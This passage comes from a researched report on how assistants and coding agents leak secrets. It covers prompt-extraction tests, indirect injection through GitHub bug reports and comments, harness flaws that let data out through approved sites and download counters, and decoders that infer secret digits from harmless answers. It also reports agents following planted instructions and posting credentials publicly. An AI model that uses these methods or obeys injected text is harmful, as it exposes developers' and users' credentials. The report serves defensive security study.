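But the filter and the leak score check for nearly the same thing. The filter blocks an answer that contains text from the prompt, and the score counts an answer as a leak if it contains a secret, the assistant's name or a long enough passage from the prompt. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that an encoded password could have passed the filter and still scored zero. The result therefore shows that the filter stops exact copies, but it doesn't show that no secrets leaked.

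The attacker also had little reason to look for encoded leaks, because it kept the messages that scored highest and every message scored zero with the filter in place.

Without the filter, the combined model-side defences did better than Deep and colleagues' conclusion suggests. They leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attempts, but the highest score was 0.10. Even one readable secret would have scored 0.30, so none of these answers contained one. On the evidence recorded, these defences protected the secret values as well as the filter did, but they had only one run and the same scoring gap applies to them.

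Six of the seven authors work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product. That is a reason for caution about the claim that systems need long tests by a specialist. The attack counts are still informative, because the failures of the single defences don't depend on interpretation.

Layering defences can also make a model less useful. Anthropic's *Reduce prompt leak* says that "no method is foolproof" and recommends leak-resistant prompts only when absolutely necessary, because the extra instructions can make the model worse at its main task. Yang and colleagues measured this trade-off on the three small models, using a second model to rate leaks and usefulness from 1 to 10. Defences that only added wording to the prompt kept usefulness at about 6 to 7.6, but their leak ratings were 5.4 to 7.1 in most cases. Stronger defences lowered leak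 ratings to between 1 and 2, but usefulness fell to about 4 or 5.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) propose one of those stronger defences, SysVec, in *You Can't Steal Nothing*. They argue that training models to refuse known attack patterns leaves the models open to new ones, so they remove the system prompt's text from the context window and encode it as numbers inside the model. This can hide a developer's instructions, but a password doesn't need to be in the model at all.

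### Hidden prompts in 1,200 live applications

Developers rely on such instructions in practice. Yang and colleagues tested 200 public applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. They took attack messages from open-source security communities and sent each one ten times. Between 81 and 93.5 per cent of the applications on each platform leaked their system prompt, 1,064 of the 1,200 in total.

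The researchers couldn't see the real prompts, so they asked developers for confirmation where possible. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten answers agreed and two reviewers accepted it. A model could still produce the same false prompt several times, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 1,064 cases.

About 52 per cent of the leaking applications, or about 553, had instructions not to reveal the prompt. Yang and colleagues couldn't read the prompts that stayed hidden, so they couldn't tell how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had such an instruction. Even if all 136 did, at least about 80 per cent of the applications with an instruction leaked (553 of 689).

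Most of the leaked prompts contained task instructions rather than credentials. About 1.6 per cent, or roughly 17 applications, exposed what Yang and colleagues call access secrets, which include API keys, private service addresses and system identifiers. One popular travel planner's prompt contained a key for Amap, a mapping service. The key was presumably live, because the application used it to plan routes, but Yang and colleagues do not report testing it. Anyone who extracted the prompt could have tried the key elsewhere, at the developer's expense.

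These leaks also took much less effort than Deep and colleagues' attacker put in. Yang and colleagues used messages that anyone could have found and did not adapt them to each application.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If an assistant has the same independent chance *p* of disclosing the password on each attempt, the chance of at least one leak in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the password, the developer would probably see no leak in a hundred tests. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting the password (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

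| Chance of a leak per attempt | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |

The 0.05 per cent row matches a recent measurement. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. TechRepublic points out that this is the attacks' success rate in OpenAI's tests, not the probability of a real breach. The attacks had various goals, so the rate for extracting a password could be higher or lower.

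The measured failure rate of a refusal is usually an average over many different requests. A rate of 0.1 per cent could mean that every request reveals the secret once in a thousand tries, or that one request in a thousand always reveals it and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed request doesn't help, but someone who finds a request that works can get the secret every time.

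*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for such differences by treating the chance of success as unknown and describing it with a beta distribution. In a simple case with an average chance of 0.1 per cent, the probability of at least one success in *n* tries at the same request is *n*/(*n* + 999). This gives 50 per cent after 1,000 tries and 83 per cent after 5,000, compared with 63 and 99.3 per cent under the fixed-chance formula. The fixed-chance formula therefore overstates the danger from someone who picks a request at random and keeps repeating it.

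### Attackers who learn from refusals

When an attacker changes the request after each refusal, the attempts are not independent. The attacker may learn from a refusal which words triggered it or which related task the model will do, so the next attempt can be more likely to succeed than the last.

Jain and colleagues measured this effect by giving two groups of attackers the same limit of 15 attempts but letting only one group see its earlier attempts and the answers. Attackers with that history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while those without it succeeded in none. In the scenario about another user's password, attackers with the history succeeded in 6 of 12 contests, and those without it in 0 of 12. These samples are small, but the formula would give both groups the same chance of success because it counts only attempts.

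The same study ran 945 contests across 21 scenarios with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 0.3 per cent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, but 11.4 per cent had succeeded by the fifteenth, and the total was still rising. If every attempt had a 0.3 per cent chance of success, the formula would give a total below 5 per cent after 15 attempts. The first-attempt rate is based on only three successes, so this gap is weaker evidence than the comparison of the two groups.

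Successful attacks can also be reused. When Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful contests, the messages worked again in 67 per cent of trials against the same model, but in only 12 per cent against the other two models. A customer who extracts one company's password may therefore be able to use the same messages against other companies whose assistants run on the same model.

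Attackers did much worse in a public challenge in early 2026. The programmer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an agent a file of secrets and a prompt of about fifteen lines telling it to protect them, then invited people to extract the secrets by email. According to Willison (2026), who writes about prompt injection, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that lost 30 of 60 contests to attackers in a larger run of Jain and colleagues' password scenario.

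The two groups of attackers had different opportunities. Jain's attackers saw every answer and faced a model with no memory of their earlier attempts. Irarrázaval's *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), written after the first 4,000 emails, describes most people as making a single attempt. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began to skip emails that looked suspicious, so attackers had little to learn from. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker with 20 replies would be more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once. Willison takes the result as a sign that models have become much harder to attack, but still advises against relying on that resistance where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

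### How long to test

Short tests can miss failures that a persistent attacker would find. After 25 rounds, or 250 attempts, Deep and colleagues' sandwich defence had leaked at most a phrase or two, with a top score of 0.05, but by round 277 the top score had reached 0.95. They warn that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds may overestimate a defence. Even 100 rounds seems too few, because their sandwich and instruction-hierarchy defences would both have passed a test of that length.

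A test of *n* attempts would find no leaks about 5 per cent of the time even if the true chance of a leak were 3/*n* per attempt. After 1,000 attempts without a leak, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance is below about 0.3 per cent per attempt. If it were 0.3 per cent, another 1,000 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing a leak.

Suppose the company wants to be 95 per cent confident that 1,000 hostile attempts have less than a 1 per cent chance of extracting the password. The chance per attempt must then be below about 0.001 per cent, which takes around 300,000 tests without a leak to establish. For an attack of any length, the same standard requires about 300 times as many tests as attempts. The calculation assumes independent attempts with a fixed chance of success, so it holds only if real attackers are no better than the simulated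 one.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe the same problem on a larger scale. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to fail, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum study a method that measures near misses instead of waiting for failures. For a password, the tester records how likely each prompt was to make the model reveal it, then extrapolates from the highest probabilities to estimate the worst case in a larger set of prompts.

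The method can fail when rare prompts behave differently from common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on eleven models, using toxic prompts from real users and the chance that an answer would begin with an offensive word, and it underestimated the worst case for all eleven. They also trained a model in a password game to make its failures easier to forecast, which cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. But the forecast assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, while an attacker searches for prompts that the tester didn't try.

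A single success rate also doesn't show how the tester arranged the attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which studies attempts to get harmful content from models, found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. It recommends reporting failure rates at several numbers of attempts. For the assistant, leak rates at 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts would be more useful to the company than one percentage. The tester should also say whether the attacker could see the answers and whether the check would catch an encoded password.

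### What resistance buys

Even if a refusal eventually fails, it can force an attacker to spend more time and money. Deep and colleagues' attacker needed about 90 messages to defeat the undefended prompt and about 2,770 to defeat the sandwich defence. The extra effort may deter someone who is merely curious or would gain little from the password.

Newer models are also more resistant. OpenAI reports that on its hardest direct-injection test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. In Serpa and colleagues' study, 50 models kept the code, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Near the end of the study, the researchers held about 2,700 more conversations, mostly with models that had not yet leaked the code, and got it from only one more model.

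That is a good result for those models, but it comes from about 40 conversations per model. Deep and colleagues' attacker needed thousands of messages to break the strongest single defences. Serpa and colleagues also say that a model that kept the code may still be vulnerable to requests they didn't try. But they presented the code as a meaningless string, and a model might protect it better if it knew the string opened a customer database.

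Repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice an attack. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a model that scores each message for signs of an extraction attempt. The model works well on simple single requests but less well against attackers who adapt over several messages. The number of messages can be a clearer sign. In Irarrázaval's challenge, the agent noted after about 500 emails that it was probably facing a coordinated exercise, and Google suspended the email account because of the traffic.

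Remembering earlier attempts can help the model too, though perhaps not to protect secrets. In Jain and colleagues' tests, attackers won 31 of 54 contests against models with no memory of earlier rounds and 17 of 54 against models that remembered them. Almost all of that improvement came from one scenario about meeting notes. In the password scenario, successful attacks fell only from 13 to 11 out of 18.

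The delay is more useful to the company if ordinary software limits how many messages each customer can send. At 20 messages a day, the 2,770 attempts that defeated the sandwich defence would take 139 days. If the company changed the password every month, it would have done so four times by then. But an attacker with 100 accounts could send the same number of messages in two days, and once a request works, the attacker can use it again to extract the next password.

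## When the instructions come from untrusted text

To get the password from a chat assistant, a customer has to talk to it and get past its refusals. An attacker targeting an agent can avoid that conversation through indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something the agent will read during its normal work.

### A bug report with an extra step

The company in the running example keeps its ordering software in a public GitHub project, where anyone can report a bug. An agent reads each new report, runs commands to reproduce the fault and posts its findings underneath. Nobody has set up a broker for this job, so the job's settings contain the database password.

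An attacker files a plausible bug report about wrong order totals, but one of the steps for reproducing the bug makes the agent print its connection settings, which include a password. The agent follows the steps and posts the output on the public page, as it does for every report, and the attacker reads the password there.

The agent can't ignore every instruction in a bug report, because the steps for reproducing the bug are instructions. It has to judge which steps a developer would want it to follow, and a skilled attacker writes one that looks useful. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception used on people, rather than plain orders to ignore earlier instructions. A rule against revealing secrets may not help, because the report appears to ask only for diagnostic output.

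### Three conditions for theft

This kind of theft requires an agent that has access to a secret, reads text an attacker can influence, and has a way to send information out. Programmers often call the combination the "lethal trifecta". If any one of the three is missing, the attacker can't get the password this way:

| Condition | In the example | How to remove it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
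| Access to a secret | The job's settings contain the password | Test against a database of invented customers, or use a broker | The agent posts a false or harmful reply, or misuses the broker |
| Untrusted text | Anyone can file a report | Run the agent only on text that staff wrote | The agent leaks the password by accident |
| A way out | The agent posts in public and can reach the internet | Block its connections and have a person check each reply | The agent damages files it can change |

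David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. This rule links the first two rows of the table. A stranger who reports a bug has no right to the database password, so an agent that reads the report shouldn't have it either.

A condition has to be absent from every step of the process. If one agent reads the bug report and summarizes it for another agent that has the password, the summary may still contain the attacker's instructions. Ways for the password to leak are also easy to overlook. For example, an agent that can't send email may still be able to write to a public log.

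### Comment and Control

In April 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed attacks of this kind on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The agents run on GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, and all three companies confirmed the findings. Guan named the attack Comment and Control because the instructions arrived in ordinary GitHub text, such as comments, and the stolen credentials also left through GitHub.

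- Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code changes, followed instructions in the title of a change. It then posted an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token as if they were security findings.
- Google's Gemini CLI Action published its own API key in a public comment.
- GitHub's Copilot Agent published a file containing four credentials. Someone had to assign the attacker's bug report to this agent, but the instructions were in a part of the text that GitHub's page doesn't display.

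Ordinary software safeguards can also fail, as all three of GitHub's did in the Copilot case. One removed credentials from the settings that the agent's commands inherited, but the agent could still read them from other programs on the same machine. A secret scanner looked for tokens in their usual form and missed an encoded copy. A firewall blocked unapproved destinations, but it had to allow GitHub, where the attacker could read the result.

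Guan's own account, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces, gives no success rates. Guan notes that GitHub Actions by default withholds secrets from changes proposed through a fork, so projects that keep this default have some protection. But in December 2025, the security company Aikido had already described the same pattern and said that it affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, according to The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks*.

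The companies' first fixes were narrow. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and blocked one command used in the attack, although Guan pointed out that another command gives the same result. The tool's documentation, *Claude Code Security Review*, warns that the tool is not hardened against prompt injection and is only for trusted code changes. This warning keeps untrusted text away from the tool only if the project's owners follow it.

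Google added protective wording to the system prompt and left the agent's tools unchanged, according to Guan. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that GitHub plans to give Actions more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing connections.

Users were also unlikely to learn about the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported that none of the companies had published an advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Tools that check software against that catalogue therefore couldn't warn anyone running an old version.

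### When two reasonable approvals add up to a leak

In July 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds agents for automated security testing, disclosed further flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meged tested the agents in their default configurations on the companies' own public projects. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged describes prompt injection as only the delivery mechanism. The flaws were in the harness, the software that approves and runs the commands a model writes.

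The same thing can happen with the bug report. The harness lets the agent read a configuration file because reading changes nothing, and it lets the agent post its findings because that is the agent's job. Each approval is reasonable, but together they let the agent publish the password. A check that considers one action at a time will miss this. A monitor that also receives the record of earlier actions, like the one in *Alignment Contracts*, could enforce a rule against posting anything once the agent has read the password.

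*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes three flaws that Meged found in Claude Code's GitHub agent, each after Anthropic had fixed the one before. In the first, a security check treated part of a command as harmless text, but the software that ran the command treated that part as the name of a program to start. After Anthropic removed the agent's access to the command line, Meged got secrets out through read commands that the harness approved automatically. The last route used public download counters on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

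OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how data could leak from Claude Code through a download counter. Claude Code had approved the whole Hugging Face site in advance, including pages that an attacker controlled. The site counts requests for certain files as downloads, so a manipulated agent could encode a secret in its requests without sending it as text. Anthropic fixed this flaw in version 2.1.163.

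Google's flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Gemini CLI automatically trusted a project folder's configuration files when it ran unattended, even if an outsider had supplied them. In a mode that skips approvals, it also ignored detailed limits on commands, so a job allowed to run one harmless command could run any command. Google's update requires explicit trust for the folder and enforces the limits. Unlike the extra wording in the system prompt, these rules apply regardless of the model's output, although they can stop some existing jobs from working.

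OpenAI's Codex ran in two stages that shared a folder. A manipulated agent in the first stage could leave instructions there, and the second stage, which had more privileges, loaded them as trusted. OpenAI separated the stages into isolated jobs.

Witts reports that the companies have patched all of these flaws. Novee has a commercial interest in the subject, but the public advisories support its account. Meged credits Anthropic with fixing each flaw and argues that the attacks kept working because later steps relied on earlier approvals without rechecking them. A "read-only" command is no longer harmless if its output goes to a public page. Meged recommends tracing everything the agent can influence to the next place that uses it and checking there whether the approval still makes sense.

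### No successes in 720 attempts

The strongest evidence that models can resist indirect injection comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm to a real user, such as stolen data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs used the versions of Claude Code and Codex current on 17 July 2026, after Anthropic had closed the Hugging Face route.

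| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| The latest Claude models, no added safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% |

Anthropic writes that none of "the 720 attack attempts" succeeded against the three Claude models, which could mean 720 attempts per model or 720 in total. The OpenAI results suggest 720 per model. A success rate of 19.03 per cent matches 137 successes in 720 attempts, but no whole number of successes in 240 attempts, a third of 720, gives that rate. The 5.83 per cent in Auto-review mode would then be 42 successes.

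Besides the model that reviews the agent's actions, auto mode has a safeguard that scans what the agent reads for injected instructions and warns the agent if it finds any. But the evaluation gives little evidence that these safeguards made a difference for Claude. If the 0.09 per cent covers the same three models, it means two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a drop from two to zero could easily be due to chance. The models themselves probably account for most of the result.

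In another test that Anthropic describes, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see whether auto mode's reviewing model would catch them. The model missed 12 per cent of the attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 per cent afterwards. Apollo designed the attacks to expose the model's weaknesses, so these figures don't predict its miss rate in ordinary use.

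The comparison with OpenAI also has limits. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software and did not test the companies' browser safeguards. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The gap between the models without added safeguards, 0.09 per cent against 19.03 per cent, is still too large to dismiss as chance.

### The upper limit after zero failures

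A test with no failures can't show that the true failure rate is zero, but it can rule out high rates. As with the tests of the chat assistant, 3/*n* approximates the 95 per cent upper limit after *n* independent attempts. The exact limit is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 720 attempts, the limit is 0.42 per cent.

But the ten runs of each scenario are not independent. If a model recognises the trick in a particular web page once, it will probably recognise it the next nine times. In the extreme case, where all ten runs of a scenario end the same way, the test contains only 72 independent results, and the upper limit rises to 4.1 per cent.

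The truth probably lies between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the effective number of attempts as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated runs to 1 for identical outcomes:

| Correlation between runs | Effective attempts | Approximate upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 257 | 1.2% |
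| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

The evaluation can't show which row is right for the Claude models, because every run in auto mode had the same outcome. Pooling the three models doesn't help, because they all faced the same 72 scenarios. If the company's agent read 1,000 hostile bug reports of similar difficulty, the evaluation results would be consistent with anywhere from zero to about 40 leaks.

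Even the 4.1 per cent limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, and then used them on the newer ones. Attacks often work much less well on a model they weren't optimised for, as Jain and colleagues found when they replayed successful messages against other models. An attacker who practises on Opus 5 could therefore do better than the evaluation suggests, but how much better can't be calculated from a test in which no attack succeeded.

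### Attacks that found another way

Attack success rates against Opus 5 are also low in other tests, though not always zero. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time on one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15. The rate within 15 attempts was 5.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, its rate within 15 would be about 3 per cent. The actual rate was lower, so its failures may have been concentrated in particular scenarios, which is a reason to take the higher limits in the table seriously.

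The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 2.3 per cent.

Researchers have since found attacks that get through. In August 2026, Johann Rehberger reported one on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked about 80 per cent of the time. Willison (2026) explains in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Claude Code ran the attacker's program without detecting that it had. In a few runs, Claude detected the program and issued a command to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

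Willison later accepted a reader's objection that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an attacker's instructions. Rehberger's result therefore doesn't contradict the Trajectory evaluation, but a company's password on the same machine is still at risk, because a hostile program can read any credential the agent can.

AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a prompt injection attack. Text placed throughout a software library's source code led coding agents to run an attacker's program when users asked them to check the library for security problems. The attack worked on Claude Code in auto mode and on Codex in Auto-review mode. One of the affected models was Sonnet 5, which had no failures in the Trajectory evaluation. The exploit shows that this result doesn't hold for every kind of injected text, though it doesn't show that such attacks succeed often.

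### Is near zero good enough?

In December 2025, David C and OpenAI both doubted that anyone would eliminate prompt injection. David C advises organisations to treat it as a lasting risk and to consider whether a language model is suitable at all if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares the problem to online scams. OpenAI expects to make attacks rarer and more expensive.

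OpenAI tested its browser agent with adapted attacks by training a model to attack it. The attacker could simulate each attempt, study the agent's reasoning and revise the attack before using it. In one case, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. The company then trained the agent against such attacks. OpenAI's attacker had an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning, but real attackers can also learn from failed attempts.

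Both statements came before the 2026 results, and some people at Anthropic are more optimistic. Willison quotes Cat Wu, who discussed the company's use of auto mode at a conference, as saying Anthropic had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar suggested that Anthropic should have titled its article "defeating the lethal trifecta".

This view is defensible. Companies already accept small risks from flaws in operating systems and browsers, and people who approve an agent's commands by hand miss most of the dangerous ones. If attacks almost never succeed, a company may lose more by refusing to use the agent than by accepting the remaining risk.

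The opposing argument is that a low average is weak evidence about an attacker who can choose the method. Willison welcomes auto mode as an improvement on constant approval requests but wants more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without data or tools that an attacker could misuse. Anthropic's own article is more cautious than the suggested title. In it, Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

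This disagreement matters less when the agent can work without one of the three conditions. The bug-report agent can reproduce most faults with invented customers, so the company has little reason to give it a real password and rely on a low failure rate. An email assistant is harder to protect because it has to read strangers' messages, search private correspondence and send replies. OpenAI advises people to limit the accounts its browser agent can use and to give it specific tasks, since a broad request to deal with an inbox makes it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

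## What leaks when the refusal holds

A model that never states a secret can still reveal something about it. The secret is part of the text the model works from, so it can affect answers on any subject, including harmless ones. An observer who collects enough of those answers may be able to infer the secret without getting past a refusal.

### The missing number

Suppose a developer tells a model to keep the number 47 secret, and a user keeps asking it for lists of random two-digit numbers. The model follows its instruction and leaves out 47 every time. A single list of 20 numbers doesn't reveal the secret, because most of the 90 possible numbers are missing from it. But if the model chose evenly among the other 89, only about nine of them would still be missing after 200 numbers. After 1,000, 47 would almost certainly be the only number missing.

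Real models don't choose numbers evenly. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that models trained to be helpful assistants usually choose much less evenly than models without that training. The assistant models also tend to avoid round numbers, according to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026). A missing 40 may therefore mean nothing, but a missing 47 could be strong evidence that 47 is the secret, since *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) lists it among the favourite "random" numbers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. The observer has to know which numbers the model normally picks, but anyone with access to the same model can learn this by asking it for numbers when it hasn't been given a secret.

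### Recovering digits from harmless answers

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, turned this idea into an attack and tested it on eight commercial models. They gave each model a secret number and told it not to reveal, hint at or encode the number. They first asked each model for the secret directly, making five requests for each of four secrets, and the models refused all 160 requests. This tested the refusals only lightly, but the attack doesn't depend on breaking them.

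The attack can be described as a game. A challenger puts a secret in the model's context window. The attacker sends prompts, reads the answers and guesses a fact about the secret, such as whether its first digit is 7. The attacker sees only the text of the answers, as any customer would. If the guesses are right more often than chance, the answers carry information about the secret.

Before the game, the attacker trains a decoder, a program that guesses the secret from the model's answers:

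1. The attacker opens an ordinary account with the same model and writes a confidentiality instruction containing an invented secret.
2. The attacker sends harmless requests, mostly for numbers, and saves the answers. Fairoze and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 secrets, with ten answers to each request.
3. The attacker trains a small language model to predict each digit of the secret from the answers. This is possible because the attacker chose the secrets and knows the right digits.
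4. The attacker tests the decoder on secrets it didn't train on.

For longer secrets, Fairoze and colleagues also built a version that guesses one digit at a time and uses its earlier guesses to choose the next request. As a check, they trained identical decoders on data with the secrets shuffled, and these did almost no better than chance.

| Length of secret | Best result | By chance |
|---|---|---|
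| 1 digit | Always recovered from six of the eight models | 10% |
| 2 digits | Always recovered from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | 82% of secrets recovered in full from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits correct on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% of digits |

These are best cases, because each result comes from the request and decoder that worked best for that model and secret length. The two-digit test was also easier because every test secret had appeared in the decoder's training data. A real attacker could also train a decoder on every two-digit secret, since there are only 100. The four-digit result is more impressive because only five of the 98 different test secrets had appeared in training, so the decoder must have learned how the model processes individual digits.

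A decoder that gets 41 per cent of the digits right in an eight-digit number rarely recovers the whole number. If its errors were independent, it would do so less than once in 1,000 attempts (0.41⁸ is about 0.0008). Partial recovery still helps someone who can try several guesses. The first digit leaked most, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the best decoder always got it right.

Two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked much less. Fairoze and colleagues say neither exceeded chance at four digits or more. But they also report that seven of the eight models, all but GPT-5.4 nano, gave up the first digit of an eight-digit secret more than 30 per cent of the time, so Grok 4.1 Fast seems less resistant than they say.

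Requests for many numbers of the same length as the secret leaked the most, while creative writing and conversation revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. So a shop's assistant that only answers questions about orders would reveal less to an attacker than a general chatbot would.

Even answers to ordinary requests can reveal a one-digit secret, though. In another test, the researchers sent six of the models 178 requests taken from real conversations and removed every digit from the answers before analysing them. A decoder based on sentence meaning still identified Opus 4.6's secret digit 61 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4, answer length was the best clue. All six models leaked their digit at above-chance rates in at least one test of this kind.

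### Suppression and firmer instructions

Fairoze and colleagues think that much of the leakage comes from suppression, the model's tendency to avoid the value it is protecting. For a secret of *N* digits, they measure it as:

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ

P(secret) is the share of the model's *N*-digit numbers that match the secret, and 10⁻ᴺ is the share expected by chance. For a two-digit secret, chance is 1 in 100. If the secret is 47 and 1 in 400 of the model's numbers is 47, suppression is 1 − 0.0025/0.01, or 0.75. A model that never produces the secret scores 1, and one that produces it as often as chance scores 0. The measure averages over many random secrets, so a model's usual bias toward or against particular numbers largely cancels out.

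Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). But this mostly reflects the difference between models that leak and models that don't. Among the three leakiest models, the correlation was only 0.50, which means little with three data points. Opus 4.6 suppressed its secrets slightly less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more.

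Changing the wording of the instruction gives better evidence, because the model stays the same. With a one-line request to keep a two-digit secret private, the decoder got 5.4% of Opus 4.6's digits right, below the 10% expected by chance. With a long, formal confidentiality policy, it got 64.3% right. The figure for GPT-5.4 rose similarly, from 17% to 62%. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording.

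This test used only ten secrets per model. The decoder had also trained on a different instruction, so unfamiliar answers may partly explain its poor results on the short one. Still, the increase for Opus 4.6 is large. Developers therefore face a dilemma, because repeating the security rules helped Deep and colleagues' assistant resist direct attacks for longer, but emphatic wording may make a short code easier to infer from harmless answers.

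When the context window held several numbers of the same length, the decoder recovered only the one the model had to protect and performed near chance on the others. For most models, the leak was weaker in a more realistic setting, where the secret was one line in a cluttered memory file. With an explicit secret code and few other numbers around it, the decoder recovered 38 per cent of Opus 4.6's two-digit secrets and 49 per cent of GPT-5.4's. In the memory file, those figures fell to 3 and 1 per cent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was at least 54 per cent in both settings.

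Suppression probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers also tested OLMo 3, an open model, at several stages of its training. They found that it leaked information about the secret before it had learned to follow instructions, and that later training made the leak worse. An attacker who knows nothing about a two-digit secret faces 6.64 bits of uncertainty. The decoder reduced this to 2.91 bits for the earlier version and 1.37 bits for the fully trained model.

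### Inferring what an assistant remembers

Fairoze and colleagues also tested whether routine messages reveal which facts an assistant has about its user. They took a fictional user and everyday writing tasks from CIMemories, the test of assistants' memories described earlier. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection from 15 facts about the user and had it write the messages. A trained decoder then predicted whether each fact had been in the context window.

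The decoder detected 63.8 per cent of the facts that were present but also wrongly reported 31.9 per cent of those that were absent, an advantage of 0.319 over random guessing. A general-purpose model that looked for the facts in the text had an advantage of 0.058, detecting 8.2 per cent of the present facts and wrongly reporting 2.4 per cent of the absent ones. When the researchers adjusted the decoder to match that 2.4 per cent false-alarm rate, it detected 14.0 per cent of the present facts.

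In one email explaining changes in the user's productivity, Opus 4.6 mentioned four days of leave to attend court, and both methods detected that fact. The model also had information that the user had read two books about adoption. The email never mentioned this, and only the decoder detected it. The test covered one fictional user, and some of the decoder's advantage may come from recognising paraphrases that the other model missed. The decoder also detects only whether a known fact was present, so it could not discover new ones.

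### When the attacker designs the answer

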